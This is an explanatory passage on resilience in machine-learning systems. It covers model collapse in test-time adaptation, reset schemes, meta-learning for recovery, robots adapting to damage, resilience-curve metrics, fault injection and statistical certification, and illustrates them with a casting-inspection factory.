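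Tent, the method on which many later ones build, also trains the network to be more confident. It lowers the entropy of each output:

entropy = −sum over answers of (probability × log of probability)

With natural logarithms, a 60–40 split between "sound" and "cracked" has an entropy of 0.67, and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33. If the network assigns a 60% probability that a dark photograph shows a sound casting, Tent lowers the entropy by raising that probability. This helps if the casting is sound, since similar photographs become easier to classify. If the casting is cracked, the network becomes more confident in a mistake, which then influences the next update. In the worst case, called model collapse, the network classifies every casting as sound with complete certainty, which fully satisfies the training objective because the entropy is zero.

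Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, showed how often it happens. They ran adaptation methods on 7.5 million images whose distortions changed gradually, as when fog turns to rain. These are the average accuracies at medium difficulty:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.3% |
| Averages recomputed for each batch | 27.9% |
| Tent | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 7.7% |
| ETA | 1.1% |
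| EATA | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 38.9% |

RDumb uses essentially the same training objective as ETA, but returns the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. These resets raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. Recomputing the averages for each batch also never did worse than no adaptation, probably because nothing carries over from one batch to the next. Of the more elaborate methods, only EATA, which penalises changes to the weights, stayed more accurate than the unadapted model, and with a different type of network it too did worse than no adaptation.

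An earlier benchmark, a tenth as long, did not reveal much of this. ETA scored 43.8% on it and showed no sign of collapse. A company that tested such a method for a week might therefore approve a system that would fail in its third month.

Resetting at fixed intervals discards useful adaptation along with the errors. With batches of 64 images, the casting factory would take more than four days to reach 1,000 steps. That might be too long if the network collapsed on the first day and too short if it was doing well. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore reset the model only when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their recent average. They also reset only part of the model, starting with the layers nearest the output, where they expect corruption to begin. The further the concentration exceeds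 its average, the more layers they reset.

On the hardest version of the same benchmark, the unadapted model scored 1.3% and ROID, a recent method, scored 12.5%. Fixed resets raised ROID's score to 15.4%, and the new scheme raised it to 22.2%. Varying when to reset and limiting how much of the model to reset both improved accuracy. In a test on part of the benchmark, the full scheme scored 21.4%, compared with 17.2% when resets came at fixed intervals and 16.0% when each reset covered the whole model. When the distortions lasted for irregular periods, fixed resets slightly reduced ROID's accuracy, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while the new scheme raised it to 21.6%.

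Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small part of this benchmark, which may inflate the result, and the gains on three other benchmarks were mostly smaller. Collapse also remains common, and several methods from 2024 and 2025 still did worse than no adaptation at the hardest level. Even the best result at that level, with a different type of network, was only 28.1% accuracy, so a factory facing such conditions should switch to its inspectors.

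Without labels, the software also cannot distinguish collapse from a real change in class proportions. Lim and colleagues argue that an unnecessary reset does little harm, because training on a lopsided batch would have made the model worse anyway. Their tests support this for image classification with many classes. In a factory where 98% of castings are sound, lopsided batches are normal, so comparing them with the recent average would matter more.

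### Training a model to adapt quickly

Meta-learning prepares a model before the disturbance, so that a few labelled examples are enough afterwards. It works at two levels. The inner level adapts the model to one task by taking training steps:

adapted weights = starting weights − step size × gradient of the loss on the task's training examples

The outer level chooses the starting weights that minimise

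average over tasks of the loss of the adapted weights on new examples from the same task

Ordinary training chooses weights that do well on average across tasks without adapting. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and two tasks with losses w² and 0.2 × (w − 10)². Ordinary training on both settles at w = 1.67. With a step size of 0.5, one step solves the first task from any starting point, but one step on the second task moves w only from 1.67 to 3.33, leaving a loss of 8.9. Meta-learning would start at w = 10, where the second task needs no change and the first needs one step.

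*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) applies meta-learning to network defence, with attacks as the practice tasks. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Resilience Optimization of Artificial Intelligence System* (Moskalenko, 2023) instead uses three kinds of disturbance: flipped bits, altered images and a switch to new classes. In each round, the software picks one kind, generates several examples of it and lets the model adapt to each. It then changes the starting weights based on how well the model adapted. The model is a frozen image classifier with small added blocks. Some of these blocks keep learning when a real disturbance occurs, while others stay fixed after this preparation.

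Moskalenko scores each recovery with a resilience index:

index = average accuracy over the adaptation steps / accuracy before the disturbance

If accuracy was 92% and the next four steps give 70%, 80%, 88% and 90%, the index is 82 / 92, or 0.89. In the experiments, the model had 40 steps and 160 labelled images with which to adapt. These are the averages across the severities tested:

| Disturbance | Index after the usual preparation | Index after meta-learning |
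|---|---|---|
| Flipped bits | 0.907 (fault-injection training) | 0.957 |
| Altered images | 0.896 (adversarial training) | 0.945 |
| New classes | 0.933 (training on the original task) | 0.981 |

Moskalenko reports the gains as 5%, 4.8% and 4.8%, which are differences of about 0.05 on the index. Conventional meta-learning, which trains only on new tasks, did slightly worse than fault-injection or adversarial training, so training on the disturbances seems to have produced the gains.

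The accuracy over 40 steps has no usable gradient, so the basic method minimises the loss instead. A variant maximises the index directly by trying random changes to the weights and following the directions that raise it. The variant scored slightly higher but needed 233 rounds of preparation, compared with 150 for the basic method.

The experiment used one small network, and some of its results look odd. The unprotected network still scored 75.4% after a random bit had flipped in 60% of its weights. In a floating-point format, that many flips would have made some weights enormous, which should have ruined the network's accuracy. The result would be easier to explain if the weights were integers or the software limited their range. The network prepared with the variant was also slightly more accurate with 10% of its weights damaged than with none.

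Moskalenko, Kharchenko and Semenov (2024), in *Model and Method for Providing Resilience to Resource-Constrained AI-System*, tested a related method on two other networks. Compared with networks trained with the same kind of disturbance, the average gain in the index was 0.02 to 0.03 for faults and 0.07 to 0.10 for attacks. The abstract's much larger figures, such as 24%, come from a comparison with networks without such training. The results point in the same direction as those of the 2023 paper, but both papers come from the same group, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

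Disruption can also damage what a model has learned by adapting. *MetaLearnNCA* (2026) describes a model that stores what it has learned about a new task in a grid of 28 by 28 cells. When noise overwrote one circular patch, about 6% of the grid, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 93.4%. With two patches overwritten, accuracy fell to 81.8% on average and varied much more between runs.

### Diagnosing the cause before choosing a repair

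Most adaptation methods respond the same way to any drop in performance, whatever its cause. Paulius Rauba and colleagues argued in 2024 that this limits them, and proposed "self-healing machine learning", in which the system monitors its performance, diagnoses the reason for a drop, proposes repairs that fit the diagnosis and tests them before using one. Their system uses a language model to suggest likely causes and repairs. It might detect that the inspection network's errors began when the photographs turned dark and recommend replacing a lamp, whereas a conventional method would retrain the network on dark photographs.

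The best repair depends on the cost of a mistake as well as on which cause is most probable. Suppose new labels mark castings with hairline cracks as sound. The factory estimates a 90% chance that the customer has relaxed its standards and a 10% chance that someone has planted false labels. Waiting a day to check with the customer would cost €2,000 in needlessly rejected castings if the standards have changed, whereas retraining on false labels would cost €100,000. Retraining immediately therefore has an expected cost of €10,000 (10% of €100,000), compared with at most €2,000 for waiting. The factory should phone the customer before retraining, even though the change is probably genuine.

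A system can also protect itself without diagnosing the problem. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes a learning agent that tracks how stable its training is and slows or suspends its updates when training appears unstable. Much like the neutral state, this prevents a bad situation from getting worse, but the agent cannot distinguish a broken sensor from a changed task.

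### Robots that adapt to damage

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that used its movements to model its own shape. When it lost part of a leg, it revised the model and used it to find a new way to walk.

Antoine Cully and colleagues showed in 2015 that a robot can also recover without a diagnosis. Before their six-legged robot started work, a simulation searched for thousands of different gaits and recorded how fast each should be. The gaits differed in how much they used each leg, so some of them hardly relied on any given one. After damage, the robot goes through these steps (the speeds are invented):

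1. It tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, say 30 centimetres a second, and manages only 5.
2. It lowers its predictions for similar gaits, which probably rely on the same broken leg.
3. It tries the best remaining gait, which uses the legs differently. The prediction is 25 centimetres a second and the robot reaches 24.
4. It stops searching, because no other gait promises to be much faster.

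The robot found a working gait in less than two minutes after each of five kinds of damage, including a missing leg. A robot arm used the same method to adapt to 14 kinds of broken joint. The method is fast because it searches through thousands of gaits in simulation beforehand. It can fail if none of the stored gaits suits the damage, and a robot on a cliff path might not survive the unsuccessful trials.

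Later work reduced some of these limitations. In 2018, Konstantinos Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues published a version in which the robot keeps heading for its destination while it learns, so nobody has to carry it back to the start after each trial. Anusha Nagabandi and colleagues used meta-learning to train a small legged robot to update its predictions from its most recent movements, and it adapted to a missing leg while running. In 2020, Xingyou Song and colleagues reported that a four-legged robot could adapt to altered dynamics with less than three minutes of real data, though the test did not involve broken limbs.

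More recent methods train one controller on many different robot bodies, so that a damaged robot resembles another body. In 2025, the company Skild AI showed such a controller making robots walk with jammed joints and shortened legs. The company's videos are impressive, but they don't show how often the robots fall.

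## Measuring and testing resilience

Engineers use a resilience curve to measure how much performance a damaged robot lost and how long it took to recover, which a video of the robot walking doesn't show. They estimate how often a recovery succeeds by repeating the disturbance many times.

### What the curve yields

Moskalenko and colleagues collect the measures that researchers have taken from resilience curves. These are the main ones:

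- Greatest loss = normal performance − lowest performance
- Response time = time from the disturbance until performance starts to recover
- Recovery time = time from then until performance is acceptable again
- Average recovery rate = greatest loss / recovery time
- Total loss = area between the normal curve and the actual one
- Integral measure = area under the actual curve / area under the normal curve

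The integral measure covers a fixed control period. It is 1 if the disturbance has no effect and 0 if the system does nothing useful throughout.

Suppose two image classifiers normally have an accuracy of 0.90, and a disturbance hits both at batch 40 of 100. System A falls to 0.60, stays there for 10 batches and then climbs back steadily over the next 20. System B falls only to 0.80 but never recovers. System A loses 0.30 × 10 while it is at the bottom and half of 0.30 × 20 on the way up, which makes 6. System B loses 0.10 × 60, which is also 6. The area under the normal curve is 0.90 × 100, or 90, so both systems score 84 / 90:

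| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest loss | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Response time | 10 batches | No response |
| Recovery time | 20 batches | No recovery |
| Average recovery rate | 0.015 per batch | 0 |
| Total loss | 6 | 6 |
| Integral measure | 0.933 | 0.933 |

The formula correctly gives both systems the same score because, if each batch contains 64 images, each system has made 6 × 64, or 384, more mistakes than usual. But System A is back to normal at the end of the test, while System B will go on making about six extra mistakes in every batch. If the test ran for 200 batches, System A would score 0.967 and System B 0.911. A single score may not show whether a system recovers at all, so anyone who publishes one should also give the performance at the end of the test period.

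A long enough control period can also make any disruption look trivial. In the casting factory, the catch rate fell from 98% to 60% for 40 minutes and then stayed at 90% for two hours. The integral measure is 0.947 over an eight-hour shift but 0.9994 over a month of continuous running. Moskalenko and colleagues suggest basing the period on the average time between disturbances. This is reasonable for one factory, but it inflates the score of any system that is rarely disturbed. Two systems can therefore be compared only over the same period.

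For machine learning, the review measures time in data processed or training steps instead of minutes. This makes sense for comparing learning methods, since it doesn't depend on the speed of the computer, but it misses outages. A server that is down for three hours processes no batches, so the outage takes up no space on the horizontal axis and the curve shows no loss. The measure also leaves out the time spent waiting for labels. Inspectors may need a week to label twenty batches of castings that the network can learn from in a minute.

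Testers must also choose what counts as recovery. In one test in the review, a model counts as recovered once it regains 95% of its earlier performance. A model that started with an accuracy of 0.90 would pass at 0.855, even though its error rate would have risen by nearly half, from 10% to 14.5%.

### Weighing resilience against normal performance

The integral measure divides by the system's own normal performance, so it gives no credit for being good in the first place. A program that accepts every casting without looking at it scores a perfect 1, because no disturbance can make it worse. Designers therefore need to consider normal performance as well. Moskalenko and colleagues describe choosing the design with the highest value of

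η × normal performance + (1 − η) × resilience

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose Design 1 has a normal accuracy of 0.95 and a resilience of 0.80, and Design 2 has 0.90 and 0.93. With equal weights, Design 2 wins by 0.915 to 0.875. With η at 0.8, Design 1 wins by 0.920 to 0.906. The result changes at an η of about 0.72, so the weight decides the matter and somebody has to justify it.

One way to do so is to estimate how often disturbances occur. If a share d of control periods contains a disturbance, the average accuracy over all periods is

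normal accuracy × (1 − d × (1 − resilience))

The two designs then do equally well when d is about 0.39. If fewer than about 39% of periods are disturbed, Design 1 makes fewer mistakes overall, although Design 2 would have scored better with equal weights. This calculation treats all mistakes alike, so resilience deserves more weight if mistakes during a disturbance do more harm, perhaps because a whole shipment of cracked castings leaves at once.

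The review also mentions a simple ratio for comparing improvements by cost, the gain in resilience divided by the extra resources. Suppose a second lamp circuit raises the factory's score by 0.04 for €4,000, and another inspector raises it by 0.06 for €40,000 a year. The inspector helps more, but the lamps add nearly seven times as much resilience per euro in the first year. The review uses the ratio to measure "resourcefulness", which is a little odd, because a wealthy company could improve its resilience greatly and still score badly.

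### A robot that learned to work in the dark

Rimawi and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, measured a real disruption in a laboratory. A robotic arm sorted red, green and blue objects from a conveyor belt into three boxes, a task it learned by watching a person's movements. A camera above the belt recorded each object's colours. The robot then estimated the probability that each box was correct, and sorted the object by itself if the highest probability was at least 0.40. Otherwise the person sorted it and the robot learned from them. The person could also step in when the robot chose the wrong box.

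The researchers plotted the share of the last five objects that the robot had sorted by itself. This share rose from 0 to 1 as the robot learned. Over the next 34 objects, the steady phase, it once dropped to 0.40, so they took that as the lowest acceptable level. Then they switched off the lights above the belt. The share fell to 0, the person took over, and the robot learned to recognise the colours in the dark.

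When the researchers switched the lights back on, the robot's performance collapsed again. It had adapted to the dark, so restoring the light was another disturbance, and it had to learn a second time. An experiment that ended with the first recovery would not have shown this.

The study's two main measures give rather different impressions of the disruption. Over the 82 objects counted, the curve was at an acceptable level 72% of the time, but the person still had to deal with 44 objects, or 54%. Both are possible because the robot needed to sort only two objects in five by itself to reach the acceptable level. Setting the threshold at the lowest point of the steady phase also favours robots that were erratic before the disturbance, because they get a lower threshold and so "recover" sooner.

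The curve measures how independently the robot worked, which only partly reflects how well it worked, because a wrong choice lowered the curve only if the person noticed and corrected it. The experiment was a single run of 208 objects, with a window of five that the researchers chose themselves and planned to vary later. It shows that engineers can draw a resilience curve while a system is running, but not how much the recovery time would vary if they switched the lights off again.

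### When several agents share the loss

With a group of agents, engineers also have to decide whose performance to plot. In 2024, Manuela Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues proposed a definition and a measure of "cooperative resilience", which concerns the group's well-being. They tested the measure on simulated agents, some of which used language models, by changing the environment or adding agents that used up shared resources.

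For example, suppose ten agents harvest 10 units each, and a disturbance leaves five of them with 20 and five with nothing. The total is still 100, so a curve of the total shows no disruption, while a curve of the worst-off agent's harvest falls to zero. Which curve to use depends on the system's purpose. The total is enough if the agents are ten pumps filling one tank, but not if they are ten households' heating systems, because five houses would have no heat.

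### The same success rate at different cost

A success rate does not show how a system reached its result. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compares ten methods of controlling simulated household robots on 400 tasks, such as finding objects and carrying them to another room. The researchers disturbed the tasks by changing the surroundings, the objects or the wording of the instructions. They measured three of Woods's four concepts, leaving out sustained adaptability because it is hard to observe within a single task.

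Their measure of rebound is the recovery cost, which is essentially

sum over recovery steps of (time taken / normal time × excess effort) / normal work remaining

Excess effort combines extra planning, extra movement and accumulated problems such as risk or lagging progress. Each counts only where it exceeds the level in ordinary runs at the same stage of a similar task, so a robot can't offset a clumsy retry by planning faster than usual. If a robot takes 10 steps to recover, each lasting twice the normal time with an excess effort of 3, and 5 units of normal work remain, the score is 10 × 2 × 3 / 5, or 12. As in the formula by Paglioni and colleagues, the same recovery gets a higher, and therefore worse, score when it comes late in the task.

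For stability, the researchers look for the largest change in behaviour that a small change in the instructions or conditions can cause. For graceful extensibility, they raise the stress from 0 to 1 and record the highest level at which the robot's progress, recovery cost, stability and safety still meet a minimum standard overall. These are the results for five of the methods:

| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) |
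|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times as high. The difference is far larger than the stated margins of error (about 5 for Reflexion and 1 for CoPAL). However, CoPAL used no fewer simulation steps in total, so it would not necessarily finish household tasks sooner.

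A low recovery cost can also be misleading unless it is read alongside the success rate. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of all ten methods, yet it completed far fewer tasks than Reflexion or CoPAL. The formula measures the effort between a disturbance and the return to acceptable progress, so a method that often gives up may avoid some of the recoveries that would take the most effort.

The researchers also tried to improve each aspect separately, but improving one usually made another worse. Software that detected faults and suggested repairs cut the recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but lowered the completion score from 0.887 to 0.819. Software that stopped fruitless waiting under high stress raised the completion score from 0.833 to 0.917, but increased the recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. The stability improvement is doubtful because the main sensitivity measure only fell from 0.6788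 to 0.6772, although a step-by-step version improved by 20%.

Before these changes, the system's recovery cost was 59.1, 51.0 or 36.7, depending on which improvement was being tested. Such scores are therefore useful for comparing methods on the same tasks, but they aren't a fixed property of a robot. The evidence that resilience depends on the whole system, not just its language model, is also limited, because the three models tested all had 7 or 8 billion weights. The robots were all simulated, so the study doesn't show whether the ranking would hold in a real kitchen.

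### Injecting faults into a model

Engineers who want to test one trained model can inject faults into the model directly, just as other tests put faults between an agent and its tools. TensorFI2, a software library that Moskalenko and colleagues describe as popular for this purpose, imitates hardware and software faults while a network runs. The review considers randomly flipped bits in every layer one of the hardest faults to absorb. A complete test of resilience, including recovery, might go like this:

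1. Measure the undamaged model's accuracy on a set of test images.
2. Choose how much damage to do, for example one flipped bit in 1% of the numbers in each layer.
3. Pick the numbers and the bits at random, flip them and measure the accuracy again.
4. Let the model adapt for a fixed number of batches, measuring the accuracy after each, and compute the integral measure.
5. Restore the original weights and repeat with a new random choice.

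Repeated trials are essential because the effect of a flip depends heavily on which weight and bit it hits. The review recommends reporting the median result and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the results. These measures are sensible for comparing typical behaviour, but they can miss the failures that matter most. For example, about 5% of the trials on OPT-125M ended in collapse, which neither measure would show. Reporting the share of trials that fall below an acceptable level would show these failures.

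The same procedure works for other disturbances. To test resistance to altered images without knowing how the model works inside, the software can try many random alterations, keep the most harmful ones and generate the next round from them. The review recommends both large changes to one or a few pixels and small changes to all pixels, since these two kinds of attack give the most varied results. To test adaptation to concept drift, engineers can swap the labels of some classes and continue training the model until it stops improving or reaches a maximum number of steps.

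Swapping labels tests learning speed harshly, but it doesn't represent drift realistically. When a customer stops accepting hairline marks, most castings keep their labels, and "sound" and "cracked" don't change places. A model might cope well with ordinary drift and badly with swapped labels, or the reverse.

### Certifying resilience with a known margin of error

Engineers can't learn from an ordinary test how confident to be in its result, however many faults they inject. Formal verification can prove, for example, that changing an image by less than a certain amount will not alter a network's answer, but it becomes very slow for large networks. Moskalenko and colleagues noted in 2023 that almost all of this work concerned robustness, and that nobody was verifying how quickly systems recover.

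They propose a statistical certificate instead, adapting a method by Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. Engineers first decide which resilience score is the lowest acceptable, say 0.90, and call any disturbance that leaves the system at or below it a failed test. The certificate concerns p, the share of disturbances that would cause a failed test. Engineers choose three more numbers:

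- θ, the largest acceptable value of p, for example 10%
- η, the tolerance, for example 5 percentage points
- δ, the acceptable chance of a wrong decision, for example 5%

The procedure has at least a 95% probability of approving the system if the true value of p is 10% or less, and of rejecting it if the true value is above 15%. There is no such guarantee for values between 10% and 15%.

The simplest version runs N tests and approves the system if the measured share of failures is at most θ + η / 2, or 12.5%. It goes wrong only if the measured share differs from the true one by more than η / 2. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that the measured share is too high by this much to

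e^(−N × η² / (12 × p))

The bound for a share that is too low is stricter. Since p can't exceed 1, the probability is at most e^(−N × η² / 12) whatever the true share is. Setting this equal to δ gives the sample size:

N = 12 / η² × ln(1 / δ)

With the numbers above, N is (12 / 0.0025) × 2.996, or about 14,380 tests. The tolerance matters most because N is inversely proportional to its square. Reducing the tolerance from 5 points to 1 would take 25 times as many tests, while reducing the chance of error from 5% to 1% would take only about 50% more. In Baluta and colleagues' example, a tolerance of 0.1 points and a 1% chance of error require more than 55 million tests, which would take over 1,000 hours on a network that needs 0.07 seconds per image.

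Resilience takes longer to certify than robustness, because each test requires a whole curve instead of one answer. If a curve has 100 batches and each takes a tenth of a second, 14,380 tests take about 40 hours.

The formula is wasteful, however, because it allows for every possible value of p, including values near 1, when the decision is only between 10% and 15%. Baluta and colleagues also give a formula for telling two such values apart, θ₁ and θ₂:

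N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1 / δ)

For 10% and 15%, this gives about 1,440 tests, a tenth as many. (The version in the 2023 review has θ₂ twice in the denominator, which would make it zero.)

Baluta and colleagues reduce the number of tests further by starting with wide gaps, since it takes few tests to tell a share near zero from one above 10%, or a share near 100% from one below 15%. Their procedure then halves the gaps until it reaches a decision. It uses a stricter δ for each step to keep the chance of error over all the steps within 5%. With the numbers above, the first step takes 102 tests, and the system passes immediately if none of them fails. The procedure saves least when the true share is close to the limit, because it then has to go through all the steps. In the example that would have needed 55 million tests, a true share of 30% against a limit of 10% takes only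 4,246 tests to reject.

Baluta and colleagues applied the method to altered images on 38 networks, some with tens of millions of hidden units. The review extends the method to resilience only in theory and doesn't report a certificate for an actual system.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to the kinds and mix of disturbances sampled in the tests. Suppose 92 of every 100 test disturbances are mild and 8 are severe, and the system survives all the mild ones and none of the severe ones. It fails 8% of the tests, so it will probably pass if the limit is 10%. If severe disturbances are more common in the factory than in the tests, the certificate can be badly wrong. Separate certificates for mild and severe disturbances would reveal the weakness.

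Attackers choose disturbances deliberately. Baluta and colleagues estimate the share of slightly altered images that fool a network, but an attacker needs to find only one. Their measure tends to rank images in a similar order to real attacks, though the correlation was as high as 0.98 for one network and attack and only 0.39 for another pair. A good result is therefore some reassurance about attacks, but not a guarantee.

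The mathematics also requires the tests to be independent, meaning that nothing the system learns in one test may affect another. This is easy to ensure for a fixed network, but resilience tests are often meant to show how a system adapts. Engineers therefore have to restore the same weights, memory and settings before every test. The certificate then covers only the system's response to one disturbance from that starting point, so it doesn't cover, for example, a tenth disturbance after the system has adapted to nine.

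The 5% chance of error applies to a single use of the procedure. If a system should fail but has a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, a company that retests it up to ten times has about a 40% chance of getting a certificate. Retraining also makes a certificate out of date, as it does any test record. A system that adapts every day would therefore need a new certificate every day, or a certificate for the adaptation process itself, which would require testing many differently adapted versions.

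This method can't certify a system against unforeseen disturbances, because nobody can draw random samples from a set that nobody has described. Before the lamps failed, the factory could have certified its inspection network against flipped bits, altered images and swapped labels, but the certificate would not have covered dark photographs. Testers can get somewhat closer to simulating an unforeseen disturbance by keeping one kind secret from the designers, though the testers still have to think of it themselves.
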